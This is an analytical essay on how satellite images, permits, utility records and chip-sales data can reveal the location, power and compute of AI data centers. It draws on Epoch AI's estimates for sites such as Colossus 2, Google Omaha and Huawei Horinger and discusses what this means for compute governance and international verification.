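Techniques from internet training are now reaching the companies that own the largest clusters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, divides the chips into groups that never wait for one another, which makes training more resilient to failures. When all the chips work in step, one failure can halt everything, and with enough chips something is always failing. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, a single group did useful work only 40 percent of the time, while with 16 groups the figure was 86 percent. The real experiments used thousands of chips, so the method is unproven with millions.

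The same method makes long links much cheaper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions on connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and matching the quality of training in one place. If traffic grew in proportion to model size, a 2-trillion-parameter model would need several hundred gigabits per second, a tiny fraction of what Microsoft's network can carry. A government therefore can't count on finding a new fiber route between two campuses that are training together.

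It could still find the campuses. Epoch AI argues that compute remains easy to track when a few big companies train frontier models in linked data centers, because each of those data centers is large too. The 23 sites in its 10-gigawatt example bear this out. The smallest has 300 megawatts, more than twice the IT power of Colossus 1 when it opened. Linking sites makes it harder to tell which ones are working on the same model, but a list of each developer's sites would still give a reasonable upper limit on what it could train. (How the law treats linked sites is another matter.)

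This reply depends on companies continuing to build large sites, which they do because it is convenient. Splitting the 1.11 million H100e of Colossus 2 into sites of 20,000 would take 56 sites, each drawing about as much power as an ordinary data center. Epoch AI calculates that passing data through dozens of sites adds almost no delay, so the network would not prevent this. The company would have to find 56 locations, hire staff for all of them and keep the links working. It would gain little from this at present, but strict rules that applied only to very large sites would give it a reason to try.

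## What satellites and public records show

Premise 2 is that outsiders can list each developer's sites without the companies' help. Such a list would put a rough ceiling on what each developer could train. The easiest test of the premise is sites whose owners aren't trying to hide them, and Epoch AI's database is the most useful evidence because Epoch AI publishes its method as well as its results. The database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites and by August 2026 covered 75 across North America, Europe and Asia.

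### Finding a site

Epoch AI's researchers learn of most sites from company announcements, news stories, social media or commercial databases, then look for them in satellite images. For example, they learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. They knew the county but not the address, so they scanned images of the area and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings on it because they had already studied Amazon's site in Indiana. They found other sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centers they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park. When scanning fails, they search for documents, and a permit often gives the address.

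Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at about ten meters per pixel, are sharp enough to show cleared land and large roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes images of 30 centimeters per pixel or better, which Epoch AI has to buy. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars. A government could easily afford that, but a residents' group might not be able to afford regular images of even one site.

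The sites are large enough to see in satellite images. Epoch AI traced the edges of cleared land and measured 0.39 square kilometers for Colossus 1, 3.5 for Stargate Abilene and 11 for Meta's Hyperion. But area is a poor guide to computing power. Abilene covers nine times as much land as Colossus 1 but has about 2.4 times the IT power.

A large roof could also belong to a warehouse or a factory, so Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation together. The cooling units are boxes with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof. The generators, usually diesel, stand in rows alongside, and the substation is typically a gray slab covered with electrical equipment and cables. The Federation adds that a big building with nothing but trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Some of these clues vary by country, and in the United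 Arab Emirates and China, for example, the substation may be inside its own building.

Telling an AI data center from an ordinary one is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite images are unlikely to show the difference. It cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to non-AI computing, so most data centers an analyst found would have had no AI chips. Unusually heavy cooling suggests AI, but analysts usually find out from a document or a company statement. The Federation's author, a trained image analyst, also thinks satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Outsiders therefore mostly find these sites through what other people have already written about them.

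### Permits and utility records

Builders in the United States have to file for permits with local authorities, many of which put the documents online. The most useful is usually the air quality permit, which a data center needs because its diesel generators pollute. It lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators have often installed enough backup power to run the whole site, so adding up the generators' capacities gives an estimate of peak demand. However, Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Permit applications may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

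State and local laws differ on which construction records are public, and some records never become public, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The differences are even greater outside the United States. Without permits, an analyst can measure what is already built on a site but has much less idea of what the owner will add.

Permits also describe plans, which may differ from what a company builds. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) describes a large discrepancy at the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2. In March 2026 Mississippi issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines, all with equipment to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Construction ran late, and by August the site had 69 turbines, most of them temporary units without that equipment. The permit was in the name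 of MZX Tech LLC, so anyone who searched the state's records for "xAI" could easily have missed it.

Electric utilities know how much power each customer draws and when a new connection will be ready. They don't always publish this information, but some of it becomes public. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new large loads in 2024, many of them data centers. But large loads can also be cryptocurrency mines. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a federal count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, the largest drawing up to 500. A 10-megawatt AI cluster would not stand out among them, but a gigawatt site would, because it draws at least twice as much as the largest mine.

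### From cooling equipment to power

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to be roughly in proportion to the computers' power. Epoch AI's researchers first identify the type of cooling unit. They then count the units and their fans, measure the fans and the floor area, and estimate each unit's capacity with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas turn the result into power:

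IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment removes along with heat from the computers. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Companies usually publish an average over the year (Google's was 1.09 in 2025), but cooling uses the most power on hot days, so the peak ratio is higher. Epoch AI estimates this peak at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators.

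One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a good check on the cooling model. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model calculates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gives the capacity in a different form, as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat:

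144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, even though one comes from a photograph of fans and the other from a paper record.

The match confirms the building's cooling capacity, but not its IT power. Total cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, the building should have at least 175 megawatts of IT power (210.5 ÷ 1.2). Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts for each building and gives no reason for the gap. Google may have installed spare towers, or cooling for non-AI computers, which Epoch AI leaves out of its compute figures. Someone who applied the formula to the photograph alone would have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of more than two.

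### From power to chips

Companies occasionally disclose the type and number of chips at a site. Epoch AI can then calculate IT power from the chips, which it trusts more than its estimate from cooling. But published chip counts can be ambiguous. NVIDIA's GB200 is a "superchip" containing two B200 GPUs, and a GB200 NVL72 is a whole rack of 72 GPUs. In Epoch AI's experience, a company that announces 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 individual GPUs rather than 50,000 racks, which would contain 3.6 million GPUs.

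More often, nobody outside the company knows which chips are in the building. Epoch AI then infers the type from its estimates of which chips the owner was buying at the time, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. It assumes, for example, that a Google building opened in early 2026 holds a mixture of Google's sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs. The number of chips follows from the power:

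number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead is Epoch AI's usual allowance of 14 percent for other computing equipment. With 145 megawatts of IT power, a data center could run about 100,000 H100s, or enough of the chips that xAI first installed at Colossus 2 to provide about 170,000 H100e. An analyst who knew the exact power but assumed the older H100s could therefore underestimate the compute by about two-fifths.

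The Omaha site has three finished buildings, each with an estimated 79 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the first, which opened in April 2024, has 40,000 H100e. The second, from November 2024, has 48,000, and the third, which probably opened in June 2026, has 111,000. The nearly threefold difference between the first and third comes entirely from assumptions about which TPUs Google installed. Epoch AI projects about 400,000 H100e for a fifth building, due in 2028 with the same power. These assumptions are reasonable, since a company has little reason to fill a new building with old chips. But the H100e figures for a site like this depend heavily on knowledge of Google's purchases, and photographs can't show whether Google installed different chips than expected.

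The method could also become circular. Epoch AI estimates how many chips xAI owns partly by studying xAI's data centers, so it can't use the ownership figure to check the sites. It says it relies only on ownership data from independent sources. For xAI, it often has to fall back on the company's own statements. An entry on Colossus 2, quoted by 404 Media, counts 110,000 chips as running based on turbines that looked connected and earlier posts by Musk.

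### Six estimates for Abilene

Stargate Abilene is unusually well documented. Crusoe, the developer, described its power and chips in a 2024 report, and the substations, gas turbines and cooling units are all visible from above. Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's facility power, some taken from direct reports and others calculated with the cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI judged 147 to be the most trustworthy.

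The range for all eight buildings is 1.1 to 1.5 gigawatts. The chosen figure gives 1.18, close to the 1.2 gigawatts in OpenAI and Oracle's plan. However, the six sources are less independent than they appear. Engineers presumably sized the substations, cooling and turbines for the same planned load, so all three would give similar estimates even if the halls were half empty. This helps explain how Epoch AI could estimate Abilene's final size well but still, in April 2026, credit the site with far more running equipment than Oracle reported.

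The spread also suggests how reliable a single source is. Even at one of the best-documented AI sites, the highest estimate is 37 percent above the lowest. An analyst with only one source for a site could have either the high or the low figure and be unable to tell which.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI's IT power estimates have a wide margin of error. About 80 percent are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if a site is estimated at 1,000 megawatts, there is about a one in five chance that the true figure is below about 710 or above 1,400.

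The evidence for this figure is encouraging but limited. According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost perfect. In cases where it compared the model's estimate with another value, such as one based on the number of chips, the estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that value. However, the largest error was bigger before Epoch AI tuned the model with the same reference data, so the model will probably do somewhat worse on sites not used in the tuning.

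Epoch AI's researchers correctly counted the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin but mistook them for evaporative cooling towers. The model returned 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for the same fan area. The error was easy to catch because the result was far too high, but one that made a site look 40 percent too large might have gone into the database unnoticed.

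Colossus 1 has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, which makes its power capacity harder to estimate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. At some sites the model doesn't work at all. Amazon's standard data center, for example, has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

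A satellite estimate that could be off by a factor of 1.4 is good enough to distinguish a gigawatt site from a 100-megawatt one, or to work out roughly which companies have the most capacity. It would not prove that a company had crossed a legal threshold unless the site was well above it. If the law set a limit of one gigawatt and the estimate was 1.1 gigawatts, the owner could plausibly reply that the true figure was 0.9. The government would then need to see the electricity bills or send an inspector.

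### The half that is not on the map

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The worldwide total comes from estimates of chip sales, because most chips appear in a manufacturer's accounts wherever they end up.

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that roughly 15 million H100e had been delivered to customers. Even if the total hadn't grown since, the missing 54 percent would be about 8 million H100e, enough for 80 clusters the size of Colossus 1 when it opened. If only a fifth were missing, the optimistic end of the interval, that would still be enough for more than 30.

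It doesn't follow that 80 such clusters exist unobserved, because much of the unmapped compute is likely to be in smaller or older buildings. Epoch AI deliberately starts with the largest sites, leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 with a few exceptions, and says that many sites below 100 megawatts are probably missing. Its database therefore probably covers a larger share of the biggest training clusters than of AI compute as a whole, but nobody can say how much larger without a list of the sites it has missed.

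Sites missing from the database are not necessarily hard to find. The 13 sites in the original database held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. Coverage has tripled in 13 months, partly because those sites grew and partly because the researchers had time to look at more places. A government that could question utilities, customs officers and tax authorities should be much better at finding sites in its own country than a research group with a budget for satellite images.

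The gap is a bigger problem for rules with low thresholds. A site of 24 to 40 megawatts is enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI covers sites of that size least. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers even smaller sites, where developers link clusters of 5,000 H100s that draw about 6 megawatts per cluster. It recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on detecting buildings, although it would use both methods. Epoch AI's coverage estimate modestly supports the same approach, because without chip sales figures nobody would know how much computing capacity the site data misses.

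### Checking announcements against images

Satellite images are more useful for following a known site than for finding a new one. The Federation of American Scientists used them to confirm Khazna's October 2024 announcement of the groundbreaking at its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and a dark strip, which a sharper image taken a month later showed to be the start of a road.

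Khazna's next announcement did not match the satellite images. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end. Images from May 28 and June 10 show crews still covering the foundations with what look like concrete slabs. The metal framework did not appear to be nearing completion until late August, when part of the building still had none. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", perhaps steel that a factory had finished making. But anyone who took the announcement as a description of the site would have thought the project was at least four months further along than it was.

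Khazna originally promised that the center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. The April announcement moved completion of the "initial project phase" to December 2026. The April 3 image already made the original date look unachievable, so an analyst who bought it would have seen the problem about 18 days before the company announced the new date.

Images from before the announcement were much less informative. On May 3, 2024, five months before Khazna named the site, a satellite photographed two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units there, which could have belonged to almost any building project.

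The Federation's second case is the electricity supply of Colossus 1. An image from October 2025 shows that the site's third substation is about as large as the one the Memphis utility had labeled as 150 megawatts. The Federation infers that the third substation has about the same capacity, which matches the utility's own statement about it.

This case is a weaker test than Omaha. The utility made its statement in May 2025, five months before the image, so the study was testing its method against an answer that was already public. The study also scaled its capacity estimate from the utility's label on the neighboring substation. Without that label, an analyst would have known that xAI had added a substation but would have had much less basis for estimating its capacity. The case is better evidence for combining images with public records, as the Federation recommends.

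### What a photograph cannot show

According to the Federation's account, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote Sastry and colleagues' case for compute governance, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. They said it is difficult to tell from the images how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they consume.

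The Federation replies that images are still useful for independently checking construction and visible equipment, and for roughly estimating capacity. It concedes that no photograph from above can show the chips directly. As a partial workaround, it suggests that images taken before the roof goes on may show the floor layout, from which an analyst could estimate the number of rows of racks.

Heim and Pilz's objection is still the stronger argument on chips. The estimates for Omaha depend on Google's purchasing history, and counting rows would not show whether the racks held chips from 2023 or 2026. On power, Epoch AI's cooling model has answered a good part of their objection, because its estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4. But the model estimates the most power a building could draw, while Heim and Pilz were writing about actual consumption, and a building may have the same rooftop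 fans whether it is full or empty.

Two newer kinds of satellite measurement partly close that gap. The first is infrared imaging, which detects heat. SatVu, which sells such images, says the heat from chillers and transformers in its picture of a large American data center shows which parts of the site are active. SatVu has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because Epoch AI drew similar conclusions from infrared drone video of Prometheus. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which the Federation expects to be sharp enough to show useful details of buildings.

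Exhaust gases are another sign of activity. Gauld and colleagues studied the gas plant at Colossus 2 using TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over the United States every hour. Each TEMPO pixel covers about 2 by 4.5 kilometers, too coarse to show the plant itself. The researchers therefore averaged two weeks of images at a time, rotating each one to align the wind direction so that the plumes lined up. They subtracted the city's background pollution, measured before the turbines arrived, and calibrated the results against seven power plants with monitors on their chimneys.

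Researchers first detected nitrogen oxides from the plant in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms an hour. After February 2026 the average was 870 kilograms an hour, roughly 19 times what they would expect from the 41 turbines in the permit. Emissions rose more slowly than the number of turbines, which suggests that some turbines were idle, something a photograph would not have shown.

The method has a narrow range of use, however. By Epoch AI's dates, Colossus 2 had been operating for about two months when TEMPO first detected the plume. If the turbines had emitted only as much as the permit implied, about 47 kilograms an hour, the analysis would not have detected their emissions. A site that takes all its power from the grid has no plume of its own to measure. Neither heat nor exhaust shows whether a site is training a model or answering customers' questions.

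These measurements also don't identify the customer. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks the entry "speculative", even though the owner is certain and the cooling system is recorded to the gallon. The table shows how much each source reveals about the four parts of visibility.

| Source | Existence | Size | User | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial photographs | Good for confirming a site after a tip, poor for finding one from scratch | Peak IT power, usually within a factor of 1.4; compute only with a guess about the chips | No, though the design may suggest the owner | No |
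| Infrared images | Help confirm a known site | Which parts are active | No | Running or idle, but not training or inference |
| Pollution measurements | Only for a plant with high emissions | A rough trend in power generation | No | Running or idle, but not training or inference |
| Permits | Yes, where authorities publish them | Planned buildings, generators and turbines | Sometimes the owner, perhaps under an unfamiliar name; rarely a tenant | Rarely |
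| Utility statements | Yes, if the utility publishes them | Power supplied now and promised later | Sometimes the customer, but not who rents the chips | No |
| Company statements | Yes, if the company chooses | Often chips or power, sometimes before they are running | Sometimes, but many rental deals are secret | Occasionally, and hard to check |
| Chip sales figures | No, they give no location | Totals for the world or for one owner | The owner of the chips, not the tenant | No |

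## What rival companies and governments can learn about each other's clusters

Most of the sites Epoch AI has measured belong to American companies that filed permits and issued press releases. Premise 2, that outsiders can find and measure clusters, is harder to satisfy when the owner prefers to disclose nothing, as companies do with competitors and governments do with rivals.

### What competitors can find out

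A company can pay for more detail than Epoch AI's free database offers. SemiAnalysis sells a model of individual sites, built partly from satellite images, which companies use for forecasting and business intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some of the findings appear in the firm's newsletter. By August 22, 2025, its analysts had counted 119 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2, or about 200 megawatts of cooling, and worked out that this was enough for roughly 110,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. Colossus 2 opened with that many chips in October, so a competitor could have known the size of its first phase about two months in advance. (The chillers may not have been the only clue, since Musk had already posted about racks at the site in July.)

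At least one competitor apparently inspected Colossus 1 from the air. The Information's *How Elon Musk's Supercomputer Freaked Out AI Rivals* describes a propeller plane making several passes over the site while employees of a data center competitor took photographs and videos. They noted the gas turbines and looked for clues about how xAI was cooling the servers. The account relies on one person with direct knowledge of the flight, but the reporter also saw photographs, so it is probably true. A "data center competitor" could be a cloud company or a landlord, so the story isn't evidence that an AI developer such as OpenAI sent the plane. The passengers could not have counted the chips from the air, but they could have estimated roughly how many the site could support from the turbines and cooling equipment.

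Builders also volunteer a lot of information, because a huge new site impresses investors and potential employees. In July 2026, shares in Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer formerly called Zhipu, rose 37 percent in a day after reports that it had completed a 1-gigawatt data center. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, notes that the shares had fallen more than 40 percent over the previous week and that Z.ai had also bought a software company, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to the data center.

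This gives companies a reason to exaggerate, so a competitor may learn more from a photograph that lowers its estimate than from one that raises it. The images of Colossus 2, for example, lowered estimates after Musk's gigawatt announcement.

### Huawei's site in Horinger

China can learn more about American clusters than the United States can learn about Chinese ones. Chinese officials can study American sites through the same permits, company filings and free databases as everyone else. American analysts studying China have satellite images and announcements by companies and local governments. Local officials like to publicize big projects, so these sources reveal more than one might expect. For example, construction at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, began with an official ceremony in October 2023, and in September 2026 a local government announced that the final paperwork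 for one of the buildings was complete.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the site had 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute and 18 percent of its power. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e, which would reduce Horinger's share of compute to between 5 and 6 percent.

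Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power in several steps. Crews cleared land for three zones at the same time, but only two later got enough cooling equipment to suggest AI chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the study, reports that the cooling equipment on four buildings in those two zones can remove 286 megawatts of heat. Epoch AI compared this with the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). It also allowed for empty racks, since data centers in the surrounding development zone are reportedly about 76 percent occupied. Seventy-six percent of 286 is 217 megawatts, almost exactly the IT power Epoch AI expects once the last of the four buildings opens in December 2026.

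Epoch AI then inferred from Huawei's sales that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, and 8,000 older 910Bs.

The researchers looked at the fans to judge which buildings were working. A spinning fan leaves colored smears in a satellite image, probably because the camera records each color at a slightly different moment. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above some of Building 1's cooling towers but not above Building 4's, and a crane still stood over Building 4. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Building 5 followed in August, which raised the estimate from 41,000 to 81,000 H100e.

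Moving fans are better evidence than a finished roof, but they don't show how full a building is. The 76 percent is an average for the area, and Huawei may have filled its own halls faster or more slowly than its neighbors. This uncertainty has little effect on the comparison with Colossus 2, because even if every rack were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e, only a tenth of Colossus 2's total.

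### Why the type of chip matters more in China

Analysts usually know which company is buying which chips for a large American site, but a Chinese site could hold a much wider range of chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) estimates that NVIDIA legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly models it had weakened to comply with American export rules. Smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of better ones. Huawei reportedly made another 200,000 that year.

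Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, in Hebei province, has almost exactly the same power as Horinger. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that it has only two-fifths of Horinger's compute, on the assumption that it uses NVIDIA's H20, one of the weakened chips.

| Site | Estimated chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangbei | NVIDIA H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |
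| Horinger | Huawei 910C and 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |

If Zhangbei held the same chips as Horinger, it would have about 80,000 H100e. With the chips used in Colossus 2, which Alibaba can't legally buy, it would have about 200,000. The buildings would look the same from above, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of six even if the power figure were exact. An error that large is unlikely, because smuggling that many chips would be hard, but only evidence about chip supplies can rule it out.

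Half of Zhangbei's listed compute is also a forecast. In Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image, from December 2025, snow appeared to have settled in the fan openings of some chillers on Buildings 4 and 5. Warm air would have melted the snow, so those chillers were probably not running. Epoch AI assumed that Buildings 4 to 6 would open in early January, which doubled its estimate of the site's compute from 16,000 to 32,000 H100e.

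The database includes a Chinese site larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers this site, which the data center company VNET runs elsewhere in Inner Mongolia. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, may own and use the chips, but Epoch AI marks both claims as speculative.

### Announced gigawatts and available chips

The Z.ai data center that moved the share price would be far larger than any of these Chinese sites. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* summarizes a Bloomberg report that relied on one unnamed source. The source said Z.ai had finished building the site, equipped it only with Chinese chips and switched on part of it. The source didn't give a cost, a construction timeline or the location that outsiders would need to check the claim against satellite images.

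Rivals can compare the number of chips Z.ai's site would need with Huawei's production, since Huawei is the likely supplier. Horinger has about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power for each chip. At that rate, a gigawatt would run about 660,000 chips if it is all IT power, or about 475,000 if it includes cooling. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. To fill the site by July, Z.ai would have needed between about a third and nearly half of Huawei's expected output for all of 2026, while many other Chinese companies were trying to buy the same chips.

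The reported gigawatt is therefore probably what the buildings and electrical equipment can support when full. Bloomberg's source also said that Z.ai had built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need only about 15 megawatts, so the report could be accurate even if the working part of the site uses much less than a gigawatt.

An announcement in August 2026 concerned a still larger site. w.media's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI infrastructure campus in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that the energy company Envision had put it into service "with 2 GW of capacity". Filling it would take roughly a million Huawei chips, and possibly 1.3 million.

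A chip order is more informative than a power figure. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. Each has about half the speed of an H100, so the order would come to about 80,000 H100e, roughly the same as Horinger. It would be half of the 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The order is plausible but would take time to fill. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* points out that a buyer can't equip a gigawatt data center from existing stock.

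Confusing working capacity with planned capacity could badly mislead a government. In November 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2's working IT power at 946 megawatts, rising to 1,531 megawatts when the site is complete. Someone who compared the working figure with the gigawatt Z.ai has announced would conclude that China had overtaken the United States. Even if the Z.ai site were full, its Huawei chips would give it less than half the compute of Colossus 2.

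### Could a very large cluster go unnoticed?

National chip counts are too rough to show whether a country has an undisclosed cluster. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled, made in China or rented abroad, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. A separate calculation, based on what China's AI models need for training and use, gave nearly the same figure. Yet ChinaTalk is confident of the number only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because smuggling and foreign rentals are hard to measure. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the total at 4.6 million, including about a million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. A cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents would be less than 4 percent of even the lower total, so leaving one out would barely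 change either estimate.

Physical evidence is more useful at that size. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, puts the lower limit for satellite detection at about 10,000 H100e, or 10 megawatts. At that scale, the cooling equipment looks too large for the building, whereas smaller sites have the same kind of equipment as ordinary commercial buildings. The figure comes from a single test of image-recognition software, which identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The figure is a reasonable guide to what civilian researchers can detect, but intelligence agencies may do better.

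A government that found data centers would still have to work out which ones held AI chips. A 2023 estimate found between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. The number has surely grown since, but an intelligence agency could still check them one by one.

Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. That range matters for the rules governments might want to enforce, because 20,000 H100e are enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

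Koopmanschap and Barten base their upper limit for a hidden cluster on chip records. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million unexplained. If those chips were as fast as H100s, together they would be nearly as powerful as Colossus 2 in mid-2026. The records alone therefore don't rule out a hidden cluster of frontier size. But one is very unlikely, because its owner would have to gather most of the world's unexplained chips in one place, supply them with as much electricity as a city uses, dispose of the heat and keep a large workforce quiet.

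### Evidence for an international agreement

Researchers who study how countries could verify an AI agreement generally want several kinds of evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) finds that countries can detect large AI sites and unusual patterns in electricity use, chip imports and payments without the other side's consent. These methods are weak against determined concealment, and they can't show whether a developer is breaking a rule about what it trains. Inspections are more reliable, but the host country has to agree to them.

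Electricity use is most helpful for learning about large sites. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest watching both the grid and off-grid power plants. A country can power a large cluster off the grid, so grid data alone can't rule one out. Detailed readings from a site can reveal more. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that power data can reveal training and that disguising a run is expensive. A foreign government would normally need the owner's cooperation to get detailed site readings.

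Scher and Thiergart also rate human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. These sources can reveal what a site is for, which satellites can't. But a small site employs fewer people, so it has fewer potential informants.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) divides inspection into two jobs, finding undeclared data centers and finding unreported chips inside declared ones. Satellite images and purchases of data center equipment can help reveal an undeclared building. Chips added to a known building may not be visible from outside, so inspectors have to go in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds checks of supplier records and of whether a company's stated use of its compute is plausible. Supplier records are useful because data centers need many specialized parts besides chips. As an example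 of an implausible use, an AI company might claim to have spent a billion dollars of compute on weather simulations.

| Evidence | What it can show | What the other government needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | Large loads; possibly training, with detailed readings | Surveillance, or help from the utility or owner | Other industries use as much, and some sites generate their own |
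| Heat | Whether a suspected site is running | A satellite | Can't show what the computers are doing |
| Chip sales | How many chips exist and who bought them | Records from manufacturers and customs | No location; smuggled and rented chips are hard to count |
| Human sources | Hidden sites and their purpose | People willing to talk | Scarcer at small sites, and sometimes wrong |
| Inspection | Chips and, with monitoring, their use | The host's consent | Inspectors have to know where to go |

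Inspectors can combine these methods, using a heat image to find a building and sales records to estimate how many chips to expect there. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory into a monitored building, governments would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. This is a good argument for starting early, because every year without tracking adds to the stock of chips that inspectors would later have to find. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to ship about 23 million H100e in 2026 and Huawei to produce 880,000.

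A limit on power would be much easier to verify than a limit on compute, because inspectors would not have to identify the chips. But Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much compute from each megawatt as Horinger, so equal power limits would preserve an American advantage of about that size. China would have little reason to accept them, whereas a limit on compute would treat both countries alike.

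### Does seeing a rival's cluster encourage a race?

Some evidence suggests that companies build faster when they learn about a rival's cluster. The Information reports that xAI's speed caused anxiety and confusion among leaders at rivals such as OpenAI and fueled a race to build larger data centers. SemiAnalysis says xAI's example also persuaded Meta to put up its tents. But xAI itself publicized that it had built Colossus 1 in 122 days, and the plane flew over Memphis when the cluster was already famous. The pressure therefore didn't come from outside measurement, and it would have existed even if satellite images had been kept secret.

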